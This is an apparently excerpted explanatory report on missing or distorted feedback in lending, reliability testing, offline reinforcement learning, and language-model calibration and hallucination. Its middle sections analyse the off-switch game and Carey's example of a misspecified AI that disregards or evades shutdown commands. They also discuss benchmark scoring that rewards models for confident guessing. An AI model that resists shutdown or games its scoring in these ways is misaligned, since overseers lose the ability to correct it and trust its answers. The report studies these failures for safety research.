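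A decision can also change the evidence used to judge it. Suppose a lender charges higher interest to people it considers risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. The defaults seem to confirm the lender's judgment, though the higher rates caused some of them. This is the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, considered here for its effect on feedback. Predictive policing raises a similar concern, because officers record more crime where a program sends them. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version in software. An agent writes code and tests, engineers add them to the company's codebase, and the agent reads that codebase before its next task. After some months, the tests meant to catch the agent's mistakes may share its biases.

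Sometimes people receive feedback and ignore it. Leveson writes that before the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, company audits had identified serious risks without leading to action, and staff felt discouraged from reporting safety problems to their superiors. Officials behind Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the calculation of welfare debts, also did not act on warnings they had. But ignoring a signal can be reasonable. If 99 of every 100 alarms are false, someone who dismisses every alarm is right 99% of the time, which is one reason hospital staff may stop responding to automated sepsis alerts. A new alarm helps only if people can distinguish it from the ones they have learned to dismiss and have the authority to act on it.

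### What a lender never learns

Missing feedback is harder to notice when the decision itself hides it, because the records can look complete. A lender sees which approved applicants default but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them.

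Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 15%. It estimates 5% for florists and 30% for taxi drivers, but the true figures are the other way round. It lends to florists, loses money and soon corrects the estimate. It never lends to taxi drivers, so it gets no evidence that the 30% is wrong. The lender therefore corrects only the mistakes that favour applicants. Its forecasts for approved loans become more accurate each year, while its mistake about taxi drivers goes unnoticed.

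The same kind of error stays hidden in the optimizer's curse, since a chooser never finds out about the good options it passed over because it underestimated them.

The hidden part can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the American lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16.2%. From these records alone, the share of all applicants who would have defaulted could be anywhere from 2.2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 88.6%, if every one would have defaulted. The amounts recorded for the two groups may also not be comparable, because the records for rejected applicants show the amount they asked for, while those for borrowers may show a smaller amount that the credit department set.

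Lenders try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of approved ones. This requires an assumption about how the two groups differ. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) recounts that Crook and Banasik tested such an assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses records from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. The bank had rejected the people it thought most likely to default, so the two groups differed by design. The paper concludes that the data do not identify the quantity the correction is meant to supply.

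It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates's finding that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of target cases that a program finds. If 5 of 100 borrowers default, a program that predicts no defaults is 95% accurate and has a recall of zero.

Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples may not help either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that they often fail even if the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. One reason is that they usually give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, and sometimes there are no such applicants, for example when a lender has never approved a taxi driver.

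*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, built a scorecard from approved applicants and applied it to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard classified 256 of them as high risk, 8 as medium and none as low. The paper interprets this as a sign that the rejections rested on genuine credit risk. That may be true, but nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The result shows only that the scorecard's ratings match the earlier decisions, and they would probably match even where those decisions were wrong.

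The direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the lender would normally reject. If LendingClub had lent to 1% of them, or about 3,400 people, it could have estimated the group's default rate to within about 1.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Sometimes the outcome of a rejected choice is visible without an experiment. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* studies programs that trade on decentralized cryptocurrency exchanges, where anyone can follow the market after a program turns down a trade, though the price might have moved differently if the trade had gone ahead. In many high-stakes settings, neither remedy is available. Doctors cannot randomly withhold a treatment they believe is vital, and a military cannot launch missiles to test whether a warning system's alarms are true.

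### What a clean record can show

Even when people can see every outcome, they may see little sign of a rare disaster before it happens. If each trial independently has the same probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in n trials, so after such a record the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

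The 3,000 trials in the stakes calculation came from this rule. To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials, a tester needs about 300,000 failure-free trials under unchanged conditions. If a developer retrains an AI system partway through, the earlier trials may no longer count.

A short record without failures is weak evidence about which of two reliable-looking systems is safer. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure should raise the odds that a system fails once in a million trials, rather than once in 10,000, by only about 10%.

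*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Such systems may have to keep the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission to one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

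They considered two ways around this. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

The other way was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of one another, two of them will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But programmers working separately may still make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli show how hard it would be to notice this in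 a very reliable system. If the true rate of joint failures were one in ten million hours, over 300 times the predicted rate, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures. Trying to make AI systems safe by having several check one another's answers raises the same problem, particularly if the systems learned from similar data.

Butler and Finelli describe an exception to their own conclusion. A system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real systems are like this, and add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The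 Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, is closer to Butler and Finelli and argues that science can justify only relatively modest claims. All of them accept that the method works when the required reliability is low enough or testing is fast enough, so they disagree less than the titles suggest.

When disasters are too rare to provide enough feedback, Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind the design. Chemical plants often count leaks, which are more frequent, but she says that leaks would not have revealed the growing danger before the major accidents of recent decades. An engineer at Moerdijk who checked for changes in the catalyst could have found the problem before the explosion. This method works only for assumptions that somebody has written down, so it would have missed the assumption at Thule that the sky was empty, which nobody had recorded.

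### When a system decides whether to ask

Sometimes a system can choose whether to request corrective feedback. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action with value U to the human, who knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

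Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot asks, the human permits the good action and vetoes the bad one, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the highest of the three.

This holds for any probabilities, as long as the human chooses correctly and asking is free. A robot that decides alone gets the larger of the action's average value and 0, while one that asks gets the larger of U and 0 in each case, which can't be worse on average. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's veto is useful information about U, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

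Now suppose the robot's model gives the odds as 0.999 to 0.001. Suppose also that each request carries a penalty of 0.05, perhaps for the delay. The original game has no such penalty.

| Probability of +1 and −20 | Average if it acts | Average if it asks for free | Average if asking costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −1.100 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.949 |

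The robot estimates that asking would add 0.02 to its payoff and subtract 0.05, so it acts without asking. If the true probabilities are 0.9 for the good outcome and 0.1 for the bad one, it gets −1.1 on average, which is 1.95 less than the 0.85 it would have averaged by asking first. The human was ready to answer, but the robot got no feedback because it overstated the precision of its estimate. With a penalty of 0.05 for asking, the robot will ask only if it puts the chance of the bad outcome above 1 in 400.

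Human error has the same effect as a cost. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. At odds of 0.999 to 0.001, that is enough to make free advice very slightly worse than acting alone. At the true odds, the same fallible human would still raise the average from −1.1 to 0.84. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

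σ² × (average responsiveness of the human's permission to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is the benefit from learning about U, which shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. A robot that is too certain about U will therefore treat oversight mostly as interference.

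Sometimes the robot should override the human. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In their simulations, the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. They conclude that designers need to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

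### Carey's objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to future work. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that those effects undermine the result. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the game, a system learns what a human values from the human's behaviour.

In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates the bad outcome as +54. The risky action then looks better than the safe one either way, since 2 and 54 both exceed 1. Nothing the human says, including a shutdown command, can change the system's choice, because the system expects to do better by continuing.

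The faulty system meets the bad case 5% of the time, which contributes −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does. The system is uncertain about the human's values, as the off-switch result requires, but none of the possibilities it considers is true, and feedback can only shift belief among the possibilities a model contains.

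Programmers could instead force the system to obey a shutdown command. The human could then request the safe action and shut down any system that refused, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty system that can avoid the situation in which the command works will do so. Rewarding the system for shutting down makes even a healthy one switch itself off. If the reward for shutting down exactly equals what the system expected from continuing, even a tiny gain from avoiding shutdown is enough to make the system avoid it.

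The reply is that some disobedience is desirable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether the behaviour is a feature or a bug, and places work by Smitha Milli and colleagues on the "feature" side. They proved that a system with correct beliefs about the human's values does at least as well, on average, when it departs from the human's recommendations as when it follows them. Carey accepts the theorem but denies that anyone can count on the system having correct beliefs. To guarantee that, designers would have to give it some uncertainty about everything that could matter.

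Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard. The system obeys for a trial period while it tries to predict the human's instructions, and if it predicts them badly, it obeys from then on. This would catch many errors in the model, but Carey describes one it would miss. Suppose the human always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the system represents both as a single action and carries out the bad one whenever it decides for itself. Its predictions would be perfect during the trial, so the safeguard would not stop it from acting on its own afterwards. Smith's point about simulation applies here, because the check relies on the same categories as the model it is checking.

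Carey's sign error is artificial and its 10% probability is an assumption, so the example cannot be used to estimate how often real systems would resist correction. It does show that uncertainty about values cannot replace a shutdown mechanism that works even when the rest of the design is wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, and thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL. Smith's objection to proofs of correctness is weaker here, because people can check a requirement as short as "stop when someone presses the button". But someone still has to decide to press it. The operators at Moerdijk had manual trip switches but did not use them because they believed the reactor was starting normally.

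## Experiments on how well systems state their own uncertainty

The robot in the off-switch game asks for help only when it calculates that it might be wrong, so its safety depends on that calculation being accurate. Researchers can test this kind of calculation by asking a system how confident it is in each of its answers, then comparing its stated confidence with how often it was right.

### Measuring calibration

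The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
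|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 305 | 61% | 1 point |
| 80% | 450 | 351 | 78% | 2 points |
| 99% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 19 points |

The ECE is 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 19 = 2.35 percentage points, which looks very good. But suppose mistakes are serious, so the owner lets the system act without review only when its confidence is at least 99%. Then only the last row matters, and there the owner expects one mistake in a hundred and gets one in five. The average stays low because this group is small, and the cases where a system acts alone on something important may well be a small group.

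A system can also have a low ECE when its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If it is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer, its ECE is zero. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration, because the score also depends on discrimination.

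### From image classifiers to language models

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues reported that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as their error rates fell. They linked this to recent changes in design and training, including larger networks, but left the explanation to future work. They also found that a simple method, *temperature scaling*, works as a remedy. A network computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, which the developer chooses to fit data not used in training. If one of two answers leads by 4 points, the network's confidence in it is 98%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 88%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

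The remedy assumes that the data used to choose the number resemble the cases the system will handle. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods of estimating uncertainty and found that calibration got worse under distribution shift. A correction fitted before a shift contains no information about it, so a system's confidence can become less reliable just as its answers do.

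Later work narrowed the 2017 findings. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other groups had confirmed some of them. It compares networks with and without temperature scaling, because a network's overall tendency to overstate its confidence can hide other differences. Language models departed further from the 2017 findings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, so size alone doesn't make a network overconfident.

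One reason is that developers pretrain language models to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose only two words are possible, and the likelier one comes next 70% of the time. A model that gives that word a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.76, while one that gives it 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. Training therefore pushes the probabilities toward the true frequencies.

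Later stages of training have other objectives. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from rewards for its answers. The plots, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the pretrained version was well calibrated and that calibration was worse afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the decline to rewards that favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. The *System Hallucination Scale* paper points out that human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing one AI model at two stages can't separate their effects.

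### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for *hallucinations*, the plausible false statements that language models present as fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The first half of their argument concerns pretraining. They show that errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Consider the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, where half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid when the AI model gives it more than a certain probability. If the AI model sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

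error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration and should be small after pretraining. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so an AI model can't tell right from wrong for birthdays it has never seen, and it will get many of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The share of facts seen only once matters because, by a result of Alan Turing's, it estimates the chance that the next fact is one the model has never seen. Country capitals appear many times, and AI models rarely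 get them wrong.

A well-calibrated AI model can still make these errors. A model that gives each of 365 dates an equal probability is perfectly calibrated, but when it has to produce an answer, it picks one, such as "10 September". The reader sees an exact date, but not that the model gave it a probability of only 1 in 365.

An AI model could avoid the error by saying "I don't know". According to the second half of the argument, training after pretraining doesn't reliably teach it to do so because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" however small p is. Developers choose among versions of an AI model partly by such scores, which favours the versions that guess.

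OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the release, provides an example. It reports results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of them correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. Their scores per 100 questions depend heavily on the rule:

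| Points for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| −1 | −4 | −51 |
| −3 | −56 | −201 |

Under the usual scoring rule, which does not penalize wrong answers, the AI model that makes almost three times as many mistakes scores higher. Subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer reverses the order. Even the more cautious model would then score better by declining every question, because it was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

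Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and that model may still rate an honest "I don't know" below a plausible answer that contains falsehoods.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

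Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because separate tests for hallucination have had little influence on the leaderboards that developers care about.

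A follow-up paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple way to reduce errors on four AI models. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. When the questions stated no scoring rule, this method reduced mistakes but lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the same method raised all four models' scores, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

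The method also helped slightly when the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, but this comparison is less informative because the researchers had changed the method for that case. The AI model never declined to answer and instead chose the better of its two answers, which, unlike declining, can raise accuracy.

The AI models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. When the instructions told Claude Opus 4.5 that wrong guesses carried no penalty, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. But the models still didn't decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra check. So even when told to answer only if they were more than 75% confident, they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered.

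The remedy has several limits. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour on a test that states one may not carry over to ordinary use. They also don't account for some mistakes being worse than others, or for useful answers between a firm claim and a refusal, such as "probably in the autumn". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that an AI model can follow a threshold only if its confidence is calibrated. A poorly calibrated model might decline as many questions as a well-calibrated one, but decline some it would have answered correctly and answer others it gets wrong. Test writers also find it hard to say in advance which questions an AI model ought to decline, because that depends on which ones that model can answer correctly.

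How much the scoring matters in practice is also uncertain, because nobody has changed it on the main leaderboards and observed how developers respond. OpenAI cut the error rate on SimpleQA from 75% to 26% between the two small AI models while the usual scoring was still in place, and accuracy fell by only 2 points. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they could penalize wrong answers even if benchmarks don't. Kalai and colleagues explain why the usual scoring encourages guessing, but the GPT-5 figures suggest that a developer can reduce guessing anyway.

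### Recent tests of abstention

Some newer benchmarks already state how many points right and wrong answers earn or lose. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), which tests AI models' memory for images and video, asks the same questions under two scoring rules. Under the first, a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 25% confident. Under the second, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. A model with useful confidence estimates should decline more questions under the second rule and be right more often on those it answers. The benchmark's count of abstentions can mislead, because it includes answers in the wrong format and attempts that ran out of space, neither of which indicates caution.

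Another test, AA-Omniscience, takes the questions an AI model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Live in the Future, a website that republished some results, gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the same table, GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the three on a general capability index. These second-hand figures cover only three models, so they don't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with a high capability score will decline when it doesn't know the answer.

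The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to the failures this report covers, because it tests AI models on conflicting evidence. Each question comes with three kinds of input, and the researchers corrupt one, two or all three. With all three corrupted, human annotators declined to answer about 98% of the time, while no AI model declined more than 82% of the time. Two models, VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4, declined only 13–23% of the time. The AI models also declined too often when the evidence was sufficient, so making them generally more cautious would not have fixed the problem. Asking them to reason step by step improved eight of the ten models.

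### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Most of these tests require only short answers. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether *agents* can predict their own success. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it. They picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. Three AI models attempted the tasks. Other copies of the same models, which could read the files but not change them or run code, estimated the probability that each attempt would succeed or had succeeded.

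Some copies saw only the task, others saw part of the attempt, and others reviewed the finished repair. A final group also reviewed the finished repair, but with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The average estimates were as follows:

| AI model | Actual success | Before the attempt | Three-quarters through | Ordinary review | Review for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
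| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Nearly all of these averages are too high, perhaps partly because of the choice of tasks. Benchmark writers look for hard problems, so estimates that suited ordinary repairs would look overconfident here. The gap between estimated and actual success would shrink if a newer AI model solved more of the tasks, even if it were no better at telling which ones it had solved.

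The discrimination scores avoid this difficulty, and they are poor. In ordinary review they were 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, barely better than a coin toss. The models' best Brier scores across the different kinds of estimate were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, where lower is better. Ignoring the repairs and giving every task the model's average success rate would have produced better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, though this requires knowing the success rate in advance.

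For all three AI models, estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those from ordinary review, even though the reviewers had seen more of the work. With only 100 tasks, the difference for any one model could be due to chance. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimate before the attempt was a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on an exact name that the agent had no reference for. After reading a plausible repair, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance, but it failed.

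The systems' confidence estimates usually fell during an attempt, but they fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop doesn't show that the systems were noticing trouble. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell slightly further in the successes, by an average of 46 points compared with 38 in the failures. Stopping work whenever confidence dropped would have ended many good repairs.

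Of the methods applied to finished repairs, looking for bugs reduced overconfidence the most. In ordinary review, reviewers gave 72% of the failed repairs at least a 70% chance of being correct. When they looked for bugs, that share fell to 45%. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell further on failed repairs than on good ones, as they should, but these differences could again be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount on both. A statistical adjustment of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates lowered its ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. As in the "70% for every answer" case, the adjustment corrected the average without making the reviewer any better at recognizing a bad repair.

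Asking several AI models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the attempts, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had also failed on the same inputs. When the AI models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those, so their agreement was somewhat more informative.

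Kaddour and colleagues studied three AI models on one kind of task, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded only 22 times, so the figures are rough. They used only instructions to get the systems to judge their own work, and training might do better. The general finding of overconfidence is more reliable, because a 2025 study they cite, by Barkan and colleagues, also found that every AI model it tested on coding tasks was overconfident.

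### Assumptions that nobody asks about

Almost all of these experiments use questions with known answers and ask how confident the system is in its answer. But an answer often depends on an assumption that nobody asks the system to rate. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time in the setting it was told about and always wrong in any other. If testers examine it only in that setting, its stated confidence of 99% is perfectly calibrated. If the description of the setting is false in one case out of ten, the agent still states 99% confidence but is right only 0.9 × 99% = 89.1% of the time, so it makes about eleven times as many mistakes as before.

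Some tests do include bad assumptions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises or missing information. Other questions can't be answered in the setting provided, such as asking a model without a clock for the current time. These tests are useful, but like Smith's simulations, they can include only the bad assumptions that their designers thought of.

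The bug search avoids this problem in some cases. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a repair to a library catalogue added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer assumed, without saying so, that a fetched field would appear in the results, and gave the repair an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs read the code that builds the results, found that it left the field out, and gave the repair a 25% chance. The repair failed. The bug search worked here because the evidence against the assumption was in the files. In the Claude incidents that a later section describes, the false belief was about the setting itself, which a search of the agent's own code may not reveal.

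## Experiments that withhold or supply feedback

Some experiments vary what a system can find out about its mistakes. They can test whether missing feedback causes failures or just tends to accompany them, whereas measuring how often a system misjudges itself doesn't show what would have corrected it.

### Learning from a fixed record

An agent in reinforcement learning normally tries actions and learns from the rewards. When trying actions is too risky or expensive, as in medicine, developers use *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains the agent on a record of what others did. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed that standard algorithms can fail badly in this setting.

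Many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. For each recorded step, training moves this estimate toward

r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the agent would choose there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent picks a′ because it has the highest estimate, even if nobody in the record ever tried it.

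Suppose the record contains a step with a reward of 1, followed by a situation in which drivers always braked. Braking there is worth 5. Accelerating is worth 0, but nobody tried it, and the agent's neural network happens to estimate 12. This error spreads to the first step, even though the record covers that step well. With γ = 0.9, the agent values the first step at 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, although the best it can get is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

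An agent that could drive would accelerate, get 0 and lower its estimate, but one that learns only from the record never sees the result, so its estimate stays wrong and can grow. Suppose an action earns 1 and leads back to the same situation, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the network always rates some untried action 20% above the recorded one. Ten updates then raise the estimate from the correct value of 100 to about 584.

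The network's estimates can be too high or too low, but the agent chooses the highest one, so the optimizer's curse applies at every update. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that these errors can help an agent that can act, because they lead it to try unfamiliar actions and learn about them.

One set of experiments used a simulated hopping robot to test agents that learned from recorded data and could not act themselves. The first record came from an agent that had added a lot of random variation to its actions for a million steps. In the second test, two agents learned side by side from the same growing record, but only one of them chose the actions. The third record contained a million steps by a trained expert. In all three tests, the agent that could not act did much worse than the one that had produced the data. The agent trained on the expert's record soon began choosing actions the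 expert had never taken, and its value estimates grew out of control. The record contained too few examples of bad actions and their results to correct those estimates.

The side-by-side test is the most informative because both agents learn from the same data, and only one of them chooses the actions that generate it. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated this test on 57 Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They based it on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled both animals' movements developed adequate vision. The passive agents, which did not choose the actions, generally failed to learn. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations on average.

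Ostrovski and colleagues also found that runaway estimates explain only part of the passive agent's poor performance. When they trained the passive agent on targets calculated from the active agent's estimates, the overestimation disappeared, but the performance gap narrowed only slightly. They attribute most of the gap to the network generalizing badly from a record with few examples of inferior actions. In another test, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from a record of that agent's play. Its performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games. Passive agents did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, which put more inferior actions into the record. A larger record mostly delayed the decline.

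*SMAC* (2026) groups most later remedies into three kinds: keeping the agent's actions close to the recorded ones, excluding untried actions from the training targets, and *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimates for untried actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a method of the first kind, in which a second network suggests actions like those in the record and the agent can adjust them only slightly before choosing one. In their tests, this method matched or beat the agent that had collected the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that on several Atari games, existing offline algorithms did worse than both an agent that could play the games and the agent that had collected the data. A version of Fujimoto's method did better than the other offline algorithms.

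Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from an action's estimated value, and the penalty is larger when there is less evidence about the action, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. In the driving example, a penalty of 10 would lower the estimate for accelerating from 12 to 2, and a penalty of 0.5 would lower the estimate for braking from 5 to 4.5, so the agent would brake. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains the network to underestimate an action plan's value instead of subtracting a separate penalty.

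But *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic agent also avoids good actions it hasn't tried. Such an agent is like the lender who never learns that taxi drivers repay. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found another drawback: in two simulated robot tasks, conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random actions in the record rose. Pessimism is still a sensible substitute for feedback when a wrong action does far more harm than a missed opportunity. But it works only if the system can tell where it has little evidence, and the calibration experiments found this kind of self-assessment unreliable.

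### Optimizing a learned judge

Developers often can't write down what makes an answer good, so they train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train an AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when this goes too far.

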